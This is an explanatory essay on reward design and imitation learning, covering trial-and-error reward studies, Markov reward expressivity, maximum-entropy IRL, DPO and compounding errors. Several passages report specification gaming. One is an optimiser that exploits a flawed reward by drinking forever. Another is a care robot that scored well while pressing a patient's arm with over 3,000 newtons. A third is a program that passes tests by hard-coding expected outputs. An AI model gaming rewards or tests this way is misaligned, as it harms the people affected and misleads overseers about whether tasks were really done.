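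In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with training in RL, mostly graduate students, each spend an hour designing rewards. The task used a 4×4 or 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent had 200 steps and had to avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It became thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and could eat only when not thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

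A reward passed if, in all 12 arrangements of food and water, the best policy under it did as well as the best policy under the true objective. Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53%) failed. In the easiest arrangements, with food and water in adjacent corners, only five failed, so a designer who tested only those could easily have missed the problem.

Participants could have used the true objective as the reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. All the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added rewards meant to guide the learner. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy arrangements, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent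 learned from them. The ranking changed almost completely when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. A reward tuned by trial and error may therefore suit one learner and fail with another, which counts against the claim that rewards are transferable.

Nobody in the study had to write a policy, so it doesn't measure how often people would get one wrong. But the best policy fits in one sentence: if thirsty, go to the water and drink, and otherwise go to the food and eat. In this task, "what" and "how" are about equally easy to state, and the experts' mistakes came from mixing the two.

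Non-experts also mix how a task is done into their description of what should be done. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people videos of simple tasks, such as a robot moving a suitcase. The participants wrote objectives meant to produce the same behaviour, once as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a reward (a table of scores). They got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong, although they found goals easier to write and spent 82 seconds on a goal compared with 149 on a reward. The most common mistake in the goals was to include a fact that was true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. When the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, the error rates were 27% for goals and 33% for rewards, but only five people took part in that version.

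### Why an omission costs more in a reward

One of Booth's participants reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and quenching thirst matters more than quenching hunger. The resulting reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, always hungry, even though each number looks sensible. On the smaller grid, the food can be nine steps from the water. Even if the agent happens not to get thirsty on the way there, it earns only 2.7 points for the walk, about 10 points for ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −9 for the walk back. That is about 3.7 points in 28 steps, while the agent could earn up to 8.4 by drinking for 28 steps. The participant had judged each situation by itself, as 83% of the group did, but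 an RL algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole attempt.

Suppose a programmer had written the policy by hand instead and forgotten the rule about thirst. The agent would walk to the food, eat until it became thirsty and then get stuck. It would fail only in the situation the programmer forgot, and the first test run would probably reveal the problem.

A mistake in a reward, whether hand-written or learned, has a different effect because an optimiser compares behaviours by their scores. If one behaviour in a million exploits the mistake, a random choice will almost never select it. But if that behaviour has the highest score, a perfect optimiser will always choose it, and a better optimiser is more likely to find it than a poor one. An omission in a policy can also be deadly, for example when a hand-written driving program has no rule for a child in the road. But the child has to appear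 by chance, whereas the optimiser steers towards situations in which the reward is wrong.

This still happens with rewards that researchers write for benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes a simulated care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's own reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote policies by hand that earned comparable walking rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

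*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) concludes from such cases that designers should be specific about how the agent should reach an outcome, which seems to contradict the textbooks. The conflict is partly a matter of wording, because pressure on a patient's arm is itself an outcome. A complete statement of "what" would include it, along with everything else a carer takes for granted, and so would be longer than a few lines.

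Designers also can't easily foresee which situations will expose an omission. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that people write a reward with particular training scenarios in mind, so it can fail in new ones, such as on an unfamiliar type of terrain. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants and have the agent plan cautiously in situations that evidence doesn't cover. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) instead searches for test cases that expose flaws in the reward. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy, but the reward led the automated car to crash.

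### Tasks that no simple reward can express

A designer who knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable may still be unable to write a suitable reward. Abel and colleagues study Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies are optimal under it and all others are worse.

Their smallest substantial example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. For a concrete version, suppose a robot visits two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and turns the lamp in each room on or off. The owner wants exactly one lamp on. The state records only which room the robot is in. A policy's return is then the sum of what it earns in each room, so under any Markov reward

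V(on, off) + V(off, on) = V(on, on) + V(off, off).

Each side contains the earnings from "on" and "off" once for each room, so the two totals are equal. If both acceptable policies score 10, the other two must average 10, so they can't both score lower.

"Always move in the same direction" fails for a similar reason. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a Markov reward determines the best actions for each state separately, and that every policy choosing only from those actions is optimal. So no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

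Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of policies in small environments and found inexpressible ones under nearly all the conditions they tried. People's tasks are not random, so these tests don't show how often a designer would meet the problem. Another of their theorems is more relevant to transfer. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

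One reply is to add information to the state. If the state also records whether the other lamp is on, a reward of 1 when the lamps differ solves the example. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, generalise this with a small automaton that tracks what has happened so far, such as the direction in which a robot first moved. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that the automaton adds enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so standard RL algorithms still work. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, leaves the state unchanged and uses several rewards at once, which is enough to express every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

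Another reply is to reward whole histories. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard consistency conditions for choices under uncertainty. Such preferences give every history h a utility u(h), and each step can pay the change in utility:

r = u(history after the step) − u(history before the step).

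This always works in principle, but computing the reward may require a complete memory of the past. A Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, about how they change when an extra step is added at the start. One of the standard axioms requires that a person can compare every pair of options, so if someone finds justice and mercy incomparable, no reward function, Markov or not, can represent their preferences.

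Bowling and colleagues also object to defining a task as a set of policies, because the agent then has nothing left to work out and only has to execute one of them. Abel and colleagues start from specifications of how to act and show that some of them have no simple equivalent that specifies what to achieve. The lamp example suggests that a reward may be short only because somebody has already chosen the right state variables.

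### Specifications in 2025 and 2026

Designers now often have a language model write the reward's code. They supply only a sentence that states what to achieve and usually leaves out how. The model writes several candidate rewards, then revises them based on how policies trained on them behave. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that such rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. In one run on a button-pressing task, eight candidates produced policies with success rates from 0% to 89%, and the algorithm kept the best candidate.

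Someone or something still has to judge the results. Two of the researchers watched videos of trained policies and rated whether each completed its task. Their ratings matched the benchmark's scores well for tabletop tasks (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoids (0.26), where success can depend on forces and speeds that are hard to see. The researchers expect a model that judges from video to have the same difficulty.

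For language models, automatic checkers come closest to specifying only what to do. A test suite checks a program's outputs regardless of how the program produces them, but it covers only the cases its author included, so a program that hard-codes the expected outputs will pass.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points, which another model uses to grade an answer. Rubrics usually specify both what to do and how to do it. In a rubric for medical advice, "tells a reader with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance" specifies what the answer must contain, while "asks about current medicines before suggesting a dose" prescribes a step to follow.

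Written principles come closer to specifying "how". In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using principles written in ordinary language. A principle such as "do not deceive the user" restricts how the system may pursue any objective, without setting one itself. The model's comparisons become a reward, so the principle is formally part of a reward function even though it states a rule of conduct.

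Rubrics and principles can be short because the language model that grades with them has already learned, to some extent, what words such as "deceive" mean. It learned much of this by predicting text that people wrote, so even a hand-written specification of what to do relies here on a system that learned by copying. The warehouse robot's ten-bit reward could be short for a similar reason, because it relied on a floor plan.

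## When the two methods are the same, and what a small set of rewards buys

A person who writes a reward puts knowledge into it. An algorithm that infers a reward from demonstrations has only the recordings, which behaviour cloning could copy directly, and any information it has about the dynamics. In the three-by-three maze, both methods produced a robot that goes up on 90% of its runs. This agreement follows from conditions that also show where a learned reward can help.

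### Deriving maximum-entropy IRL

Suppose three routes lead to a dock, taking three, four and five moves, and a worker's demonstrations average 3.5 moves. Many ways of choosing routes fit that average. The worker might split the runs evenly between the two shorter routes, or take the shortest route three times in four and the longest otherwise. Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the most random distribution over routes that has that average. The principle comes from a 1957 paper by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, and it is appealing because it adds as few assumptions as possible to the data.

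Write p(τ) for the probability of route τ and f(τ) for its features, here just the number of moves. The problem is to maximise the entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), while the average of f equals the expert's average and the probabilities sum to one. Give the first constraint a multiplier w and the second a multiplier ν. Setting the derivative for each route to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + ν = 0,

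and therefore

p(τ) = exp( w·f(τ) ) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all routes. The exponential form comes out of the derivation, and w·f(τ) acts as the route's total reward. In the example, w is about −0.83 per move, and the three routes have probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%.

Gammelli and colleagues find w by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is w·f̄ − log Z(w), where f̄ is the expert's average of f. Its slope with respect to w is f̄ minus the average of f under the model, which is zero exactly when the two averages match. The loop that compared the worker's average number of moves with the robot's and then adjusted the penalty was therefore maximising a likelihood. Behaviour cloning also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, but over a different family of policies.

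If the floor is wet, the robot may slip, so its route also depends on luck. Ordinary entropy counts that luck as well as the robot's choices, as if the robot could have chosen to slip. Rawat and Rust explain that Ziebart's 2010 version uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the policy. The two versions are the same when the dynamics are deterministic. Maximising causal entropy leads to the soft-optimal policy.

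### One loss in two notations

On a dry floor, each action has one possible outcome, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the next state. Taking the logarithm of the soft-optimal policy gives

β log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Add this up over a whole run. Each V appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first, and the value after the end of the run is zero. What remains is

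−β Σ log π(a | s) = V(start) − Σ r(s, a).

The left side is the behaviour-cloning loss multiplied by β. The right side is how far the run's return falls short of the highest expected return of any policy, entropy bonus included. A standard form of IRL minimises this shortfall by looking for the reward under which the demonstrations come closest to being the best possible behaviour, so it minimises the same quantity as behaviour cloning.

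The maze confirms this. With β = 1 and a penalty of about 1.1 per move, V(start) is −3.19 and the worker's average return is −3.52. The shortfall is 0.325 per run, or 3.25 over all ten runs, which is also the smallest loss behaviour cloning could reach on those logs. With a penalty of 2 per move, both losses are 4.18.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general result that, when the dynamics are deterministic, IRL over a set of rewards is equivalent to maximum likelihood over the soft-optimal policies for those rewards.

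They also prove a result that starts from policies. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and define the reward

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s).

At the last step of a run, Q equals this reward, and V is β times the logarithm of the sum of π's probabilities. They sum to one, so V = 0. The step before therefore has no future value to add, so its V is also zero, and so on back to the start. The soft-optimal policy is then exp(β log π / β), which is π. Behaviour cloning over any set of such policies is thus equivalent to IRL over the corresponding set of log-probability rewards. This holds even if the dynamics are random, because V is zero wherever the robot ends up.

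For the cloned robot in the maze, this reward is −0.105 for going up at the start, −2.303 for going right there, and zero for everything else. It produces the same behaviour as the penalty of 1.1 per move, but it only restates the policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this connection by first fitting a policy with behaviour cloning and then using least squares to select a reward that would explain it. The reward cannot improve the imitation, because the policy is fitted before the reward is selected.

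### What random dynamics change

Suppose the robot's first move always succeeds, but on each later move its wheels have a one-in-five chance of slipping. The short route then takes 3.5 moves on average and the long one takes 6. A worker who goes up on 90% of runs averages 3.75 moves in the long run. But ten logs can easily contain eight slips instead of the expected 5.5, which raises their average to 4 moves.

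IRL that matches averages then estimates a penalty of 0.55 per move, and its robot goes up on only 80% of runs, because the method treats the effects of bad luck as a preference for the long route. Maximum likelihood over the same soft-optimal policies uses only the chosen actions, so it estimates a penalty of 0.88 and its robot goes up on 90% of runs. The two losses differ by a term that measures luck, which is the value of the state the robot reached minus the expected value of the next state. This term averages to zero, so the methods agree again with unlimited data.

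Matching averages has the compensating advantage of a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the bottom. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour built a two-step example with random dynamics in which the likelihood version's loss is not convex. The loss is 1.29 at one reward and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them. They leave open whether any method for random dynamics can both make the best use of the data and run in reasonable time.

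### The same result for preferences

The log-probabilities that a language model assigns to the tokens of answer y to prompt x add up to log π(y | x), a score that can be used as a reward. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a reward model to comparisons and then running RL with an entropy bonus gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly, if the reward models considered are exactly the scores that policies in the policy class could produce.

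The proof has two steps. First, both methods choose from the same scoring functions using the same loss and data, so they choose the same function. Second, RL searches for the soft-optimal policy under the reward log π, and that policy is π. The result assumes perfect optimisation, but it holds for any number of comparisons, however well or badly they cover the possible answers.

In practice, RLHF also penalises divergence from the starting model, π_ref. The best policy for a reward r is then

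π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In their 2023 paper on direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. DPO puts the remaining expression into the formula and trains the policy on people's choices.

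For example, suppose training raises the probability of answer A from 1% to 3% and lowers the probability of answer B from 2% to 1%. With β = 1, the implied difference in reward is log 3 − log ½ = log 6, or 1.79. The model therefore predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 6/7, or 86%. If people chose A more often than that, DPO would further raise the probability of A relative to B.

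Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO also produce the same policy if the reward and policy classes match and the policy class contains the best solution to each fitting problem.

They find a similar equivalence for demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) trains a model to prefer a human-written answer over one it wrote itself. With a linear loss, its average update is the same as that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Lowering the probability of the model's own samples has no effect on average, because its probabilities always sum to one.

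### Where an advantage can come from

These theorems rule out the explanation that reward learning succeeds because the reward model adds information about people's choices. A reward model cannot hold more of that information than the data and earlier training that produced it, and scoring new answers adds no new human judgements. If every policy has a matching reward and the optimiser is perfect, learning a reward first gains nothing.

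A learned reward can still help if it narrows the hypothesis class, the set of functions the method can choose from. It can also help if the algorithm knows the dynamics, or if rewards are easier for neural networks to learn than policies.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that when rewards are weighted sums of d features, the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the model, the error of IRL scales as d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can estimate the reward's weights at a faster rate. Behaviour cloning has the same d/n rate if the logarithm of the policy is a weighted sum of d features.

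A taxi driver's choices might depend on five reward weights, for speed limits, stop signs and the like. A policy with a separate parameter for each of 10,000 junctions has 2,000 times as many unknowns. But behaviour cloning could also use five features, such as the estimated time to the destination after each possible turn, if somebody supplied them. Computing those times requires a map, so part of the apparent reduction in data comes from knowing the dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore prefer IRL when a short list of reward weights explains the expert and the policy is hard to describe directly. They prefer behaviour cloning when a simple policy fits and no reward in the chosen class would produce it.

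Knowing the dynamics can also make the goal easier. If the true reward is in the class, a policy whose average features match the expert's earns about as much reward as the expert, even if it takes quite different routes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a guarantee of this kind, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. It can hold in control problems where a cloned policy's small mistakes may compound. In a language model, the dynamics are known and deterministic, so this advantage largely disappears and the hypothesis class becomes more important.

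### Many right answers

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct written solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, but a student needs only one of them for full marks. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) build a theory of imitation on this observation in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. The learner receives m questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, and treats a whole answer as a single action. It succeeds if it earns nearly as much reward as the demonstrator on new questions, even if its answers differ in style.

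The theory compares two assumptions. The usual one behind guarantees for behaviour cloning is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, small set Π. The other is that the true reward belongs to a known, small set R, with no restriction on how the demonstrator chooses among good answers.

A small set of rewards R can correspond to an enormous set of policies Π. Suppose a single reward accepts three answers to each of ten questions. If a demonstrator chooses evenly among some non-empty subset of the accepted answers, there are seven possible subsets per question, and so 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, perfect policies for that one reward. Allowing uneven choices makes the number infinite. A cloner has to learn the demonstrator's particular habits, although none of them affects the reward.

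In an extreme case, R contains only one reward, which accepts every answer to every question. A learner given R needs no demonstrations to answer correctly. But if there are infinitely many questions, no amount of data would let it copy the demonstrator's distribution of answers.

Joshi and colleagues also show that, for a perfect demonstrator, assuming a small R is never more demanding than assuming a small Π. For any set of policies, we can define one reward per policy, which assigns 1 to every answer the policy might give and 0 to the rest. This gives at most as many rewards as policies. A learner that does well under the reward defined from the demonstrator's policy also does well under the true reward, because a perfect demonstrator gives only correct answers.

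### How maximum likelihood can fail

In a simple example, each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are only two candidate rewards. The strict reward accepts only 0, and the lenient one accepts both. The strict reward is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0. The demonstrations never rule out either reward, because both accept 0.

If we use maximum likelihood to choose among all policies that are perfect under at least one of the rewards, the best fit answers 0 on every question in the data. Its answers to new questions don't affect the likelihood, so it can answer 1 on those and still be perfect under the lenient reward. If there are so many possible questions that almost every test question is new, a policy with the highest possible likelihood can be wrong almost every time. More demonstrations don't remove the problem, because for any number of them, a large enough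 set of possible questions will cause it.

This failure depends on how the method breaks a tie. A real network trained on thousands of zeros would almost certainly answer 0 to the next question, which is consistent with the theorem. The example shows that maximum likelihood alone does not favour that answer.

A natural repair is to allow only one policy per reward, the one that chooses evenly among all the answers that are correct under that reward. This can fail even without a tie. Suppose there is only one question, with 101 correct answers under the true reward, 100 under a false one, and just one under both. The demonstrator always gives that shared answer. The true reward's policy gives it with probability 1/101 and the false reward's policy with probability 1/100. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward's policy, however many demonstrations there are. That policy is right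 1% of the time, whereas repeating the demonstrator's answer would have been right every time.

IRL is not automatically safer. In the example with zeros and ones, an algorithm could infer the lenient reward, which fits the data perfectly, and then optimise it by answering 1. The sensible answer is 0 because it is correct under both rewards. Finding that answer requires a method that uses all the remaining rewards instead of picking one.

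### A learner that makes at most log|R| mistakes

One such method answers each question with the answer that is correct under the largest number of remaining rewards, then discards every reward under which the demonstrator's answer is incorrect. But each demonstration may eliminate only one reward, so the method can make as many as |R| − 1 mistakes.

Joshi and colleagues improve it by giving each reward a weight, which starts at 1. For each new question, the learner does the following:

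1. It gives the answer whose accepting rewards have the largest total weight.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer, but does not find out whether its own answer was right.
3. It sets the weight of every reward that rejects the demonstrator's answer to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

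For example, suppose a program has to put parcels on either a floor shelf or a high shelf. There are four candidate rules for what the warehouse accepts. Under rules 1, 2 and 3, the warehouse always accepts the floor shelf, and accepts the high shelf for parcels of up to 5, 15 and 25 kilograms respectively. Under rule 4, it accepts only the high shelf, because the floor sometimes floods. Rule 4 is the true one, so the worker always uses the high shelf. If there is a tie, the program chooses the floor.

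| Parcel | Weight of rules accepting the floor | Weight of rules accepting the high shelf | Program's choice | Weights of rules 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 3 | 3 | Floor (wrong) | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| 20 kg | 2 | 3 | High (right) | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| 30 kg | 1 | 2 | High (right) | 0, 0, 0, 2 |

After the first parcel, the program drops rule 1 because it rejects the worker's choice. Rules 2 and 3 accept both shelves for a 10-kilogram parcel, so their weights stay the same. Rule 4 accepts the worker's choice but not the program's, so its weight doubles. The extra weight decides the second vote. Without the doubling, the second and third votes would also have been ties, and the program would have made three mistakes instead of one.

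The proof that this always works is short. Let D be the total weight of the rewards that accept the demonstrator's answer but not the learner's, and E the total weight of those that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstrator's. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so E is at least as large as D. Doubling adds D to the total, and setting weights to zero removes at least E, so the total never rises above its starting value, |R|.

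If the demonstrator is always correct, the true reward never loses its weight. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the true reward accepts the demonstrator's answer and rejects the learner's, so its weight doubles. After M mistakes the weight is 2ᴹ, and it cannot exceed the total. Hence

2ᴹ ≤ |R|, and so M ≤ log₂|R|.

With four rules, the program can make at most two mistakes. With 1,024 candidate rewards, the limit is ten, however many answers each question has. Joshi and colleagues extend the method to a learner that may submit k answers and needs only one to be right. The limit then falls to the logarithm of |R| to base k + 1, so submitting three answers per question would lower it from ten mistakes to five.

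The learner achieves this by performing well under every reward that the demonstrations have not ruled out, so it doesn't have to identify the true one. Joshi and colleagues call this strategy "reward hedging" to distinguish it from IRL. The theorem shows that a small set of possible rewards is valuable, but not that fitting one reward model and optimising it, as RLHF does, would obtain the same benefit.

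### Comparing the rates

The limit on mistakes becomes a guarantee about new questions if the final policy picks a random stage of training for each question and answers as the learner would have at that stage. With a perfect demonstrator, this policy's error is at most a constant times log|R|/m, plus a smaller term for unlucky samples. Behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood has a similar guarantee, with log|Π| in place of log|R|.

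| What is known to be small | Maximum likelihood | Weight-update learner |
|---|---|---|
| The set of demonstrator policies | log(number of policies) / m | log(number of policies) / m |
| The set of rewards | May never learn | log(number of rewards) / m |

Suppose there are 1,000 questions with three correct answers each, and 1,024 candidate rewards. The natural logarithm of the number of rewards is about 7. For a single reward, the logarithm of the number of policies that choose evenly among some of the correct answers is about 1,946. Ignoring constants, the guarantee for cloning therefore requires about 280 times as many demonstrations. But the guarantees only give upper limits on the error, and real cloning may do much better. If the 1,000 questions are equally common, a program that memorised one answer to each would be able to answer 95% of them after about 3,000 demonstrations.

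The benefit also disappears if the demonstrator has a simple habit. The warehouse worker always uses the high shelf, and a cloner choosing between "always high" and "always low" would learn this from one parcel, without considering rules about weight or flooding.

While preparing their paper, Joshi and colleagues discovered that Umar Syed and Robert Schapire had published much of the idea in 2007. Syed and Schapire treated imitation as a game. In each round, their algorithm finds the best policy for the current weights on the reward features, compares that policy's value on each feature with the expert's, and adjusts the weights by multiplication. It handles tasks with many steps and random dynamics, provided the dynamics are known.

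Joshi and colleagues believe the 2007 proof can be adapted to questions and answers, where it would give an error proportional to the square root of (log|R|/m). Their learner goes through the data only once and reaches the faster rate of log|R|/m when the demonstrator is perfect. Reaching 1% error takes on the order of 10,000 × log|R| demonstrations under the older guarantee and 100 × log|R| under the newer one. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, a gentler version of the weight update gives a guarantee relative to the demonstrator's score instead of a perfect one, and its rate slows towards the older one as the demonstrator gets worse.

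Neither guarantee gives a practical algorithm for language models. Implemented directly, the weight-update learner stores a weight for every reward in the class. Even a network with ten 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2³²⁰ different rewards, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The learner also has to search for the answer with the most support, which can be hard.

### When the reward model is as large as the policy

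Joshi and colleagues put log|R| at no more than 32N for a network with N 32-bit parameters, and the same limit applies to a policy network of that size. Swamy and colleagues point out that companies and researchers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same architecture, often from the same trained model. The reward model has a different final layer, which outputs a single number instead of a probability for each token. If both networks have 6.9 billion parameters, the limit for each class is 221 billion bits.

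Counting functions therefore shows no advantage for the reward. Swamy and colleagues note that Ng and Russell implicitly assumed in their 2000 argument that the reward class was much smaller than the policy class. This was reasonable for a weighted sum of five driving features, but it isn't true of a reward model that is a copy of the language model with a new last layer.

One reply is that equal size doesn't make the two assumptions equally plausible. Some transformer (the network behind most language models) may recognise correct solutions even if no transformer of that size exactly reproduces the habits of the thousands of people who wrote the demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues raise the open question of how a transformer reward class compares with a transformer policy class.

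Counting also doesn't explain why either network learns at all. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the guarantee for cloning becomes informative only at about 900 billion demonstrations, and the one for the weight-update learner at more than two trillion. Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this size on about 117,000 written summaries. Training evidently favours some of the functions a network can represent over others, so the comparison has to consider which functions it tends to find.

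Swamy and colleagues propose that training favours simple functions and can learn them from less data, even when the class of possible functions is very large. If the true reward is simpler than the best policy, reward-model training effectively searches only a small set of simple rewards. RL then searches only the policies that are soft-optimal for one of those rewards. They prove that, under idealised conditions, this two-stage procedure gives the same result as maximum likelihood over that restricted set of policies. A designer who knew the set could train a policy within it directly, but Swamy and colleagues know of no convenient way to impose the restriction without learning a reward first.

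DPO does not get the same benefit merely because its policy can also be read as a reward. Suppose that a line of verse earns a reward if its last word rhymes with "night". A reward model needs to check only that word. The policy must choose the first word according to how many good lines could follow it. In symbols, with β = 1, the value of choosing token a after text s is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp r(y),

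with the sum running over every complete answer y that begins with s and a. Up to a shift that is the same for every token at that point, a policy's log-probabilities are these Q-values. Converting between a policy and its Q-values takes one logarithm or exponential, but getting from the reward to either of them requires planning. Someone who fits log-probabilities to comparisons therefore has to learn the results of that planning from the data.

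The proposal rests on two premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. There is little serious doubt that large networks generalise far better than a count of functions predicts. Swamy and colleagues cite several lines of research on why. Gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of parameters to reduce the loss) tends towards solutions with small weights in some settings, and networks tend to learn smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones. But much of the mathematics concerns simple models, such as linear classifiers and factorised matrices. Small weights and smoothness also differ from having a small circuit or short program, the kind of simplicity that the argument about rewards needs. Swamy and colleagues also cite a social media post by the researcher John Schulman, who calls the idea that deep learning approximates an ideal preference for short programs a "compelling intuition".

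Anyone who assumes that the reward is simpler than the policy has to show it for each task. A network's bias towards simple functions also helps it learn policies, so the bias favours whichever of the two is simpler for the network. A policy such as "repeat what you see" would benefit more than a complicated reward. The bias can also lead to the wrong reward, as when Michaud and colleagues' network learned to detect whether a goal was visible instead of whether the agent had covered it.

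Swamy and colleagues found results on summarisation that fit their hypothesis. They did not measure the complexity of the circuits inside the reward models and policies, but they suggest doing so in future work. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of learning a reward first should disappear with unlimited data, because the comparisons would then determine the right policy in every situation.

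## Compounding errors: is the advantage due to the reward or to practice?

In a task with many steps, a copied policy's mistakes can take it to situations that no demonstration shows. A network that copied a driver who never leaves the lane has no example of how to steer back into it. A learned reward might still give a low score to a car that has left the road, which is a common argument for IRL and for calling the reward "robust", as Ng and Russell do. But most IRL algorithms also let the policy act in the environment during training, and BC does not, so if IRL handles mistakes better, the reason could be the reward or the practice.

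### How small mistakes add up

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on the damage from compounding errors. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. If the copied policy would choose a different action from the expert in a fraction e of the states on the expert's runs, its total penalty over a whole attempt is at most eT² more than the expert's.

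Until its first mistake, the copied policy visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that this mistake comes at step t is no greater than the policy's error rate at step t of the expert's runs. Over all steps, these error rates add up to eT. After the mistake, the policy may be in any state, and in the worst case it incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step, or at most T in total. Multiplying eT by T gives eT².

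With e = 0.01 and T = 100, a classifier that answered 100 unrelated questions would get one wrong on average. The bound for the copied policy is 100, the highest possible cost.

The bound can be exact. Suppose a robot has to walk 100 steps along a ledge. One wrong step drops it into a ravine, where it stays, and it loses one point for each step it spends off the ledge. A copied policy chooses the wrong action in the first position and the right action in the other 99. Its error rate on the expert's runs is 1%, but it falls immediately on every attempt and loses 100 points. If the policy instead had a 1% chance of a mistake at every step, it would lose about 37 points on average.

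### Asking the expert again

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced, collects the examples that BC lacks:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would take in each of those states.
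4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

The bound for DAgger depends on u, the most reward that one mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner acts for the first few steps of an attempt and the expert finishes, letting the learner act for one more step affects only one decision. This loses no reward if the learner agrees with the expert, and at most u if it does not. Adding up these losses over all T steps gives a total of at most uTe, where e is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches.

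If a car drifts towards the verge and the expert needs three steps to bring it back, u is about 3. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, DAgger's bound is about 3, while BC's is 100. On the ledge, nobody can recover from a mistake, so u is 100 and DAgger's bound is no better than BC's.

The two error rates are not directly comparable, because the expert's actions may be harder to predict in the unusual states the learner reaches. DAgger also needs an expert who is available for many rounds, but it never learns a reward. Like BC, it fits the expert's actions by supervised learning, and it can avoid the factor of T² because some of its data come from the learner's own runs.

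### What IRL can see that cloning cannot

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2021) puts BC, DAgger and IRL into one framework. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour, such as the share of time it spends in the ravine. The learner tries to match the expert's moments, as maximum-entropy IRL does with average features. Training becomes a game between the learner and a discriminator. The discriminator searches for the function whose average differs most between the learner and the expert, and the learner changes its policy to reduce that difference. Adversarial imitation methods, which later experiments test on benchmarks, work this way.

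Let g be the largest gap per step that remains after training. What it implies for performance depends on what the discriminator compares:

- IRL compares complete runs by the learner with complete runs by the expert. The learner's loss is then at most proportional to gT.
- BC compares actions only in states that the expert visited. The function that scores an action has to stand for all its later consequences, which can be worth up to T, so the loss can reach the order of gT².
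- DAgger compares actions in states that the learner visited, and its loss is at most proportional to guT.

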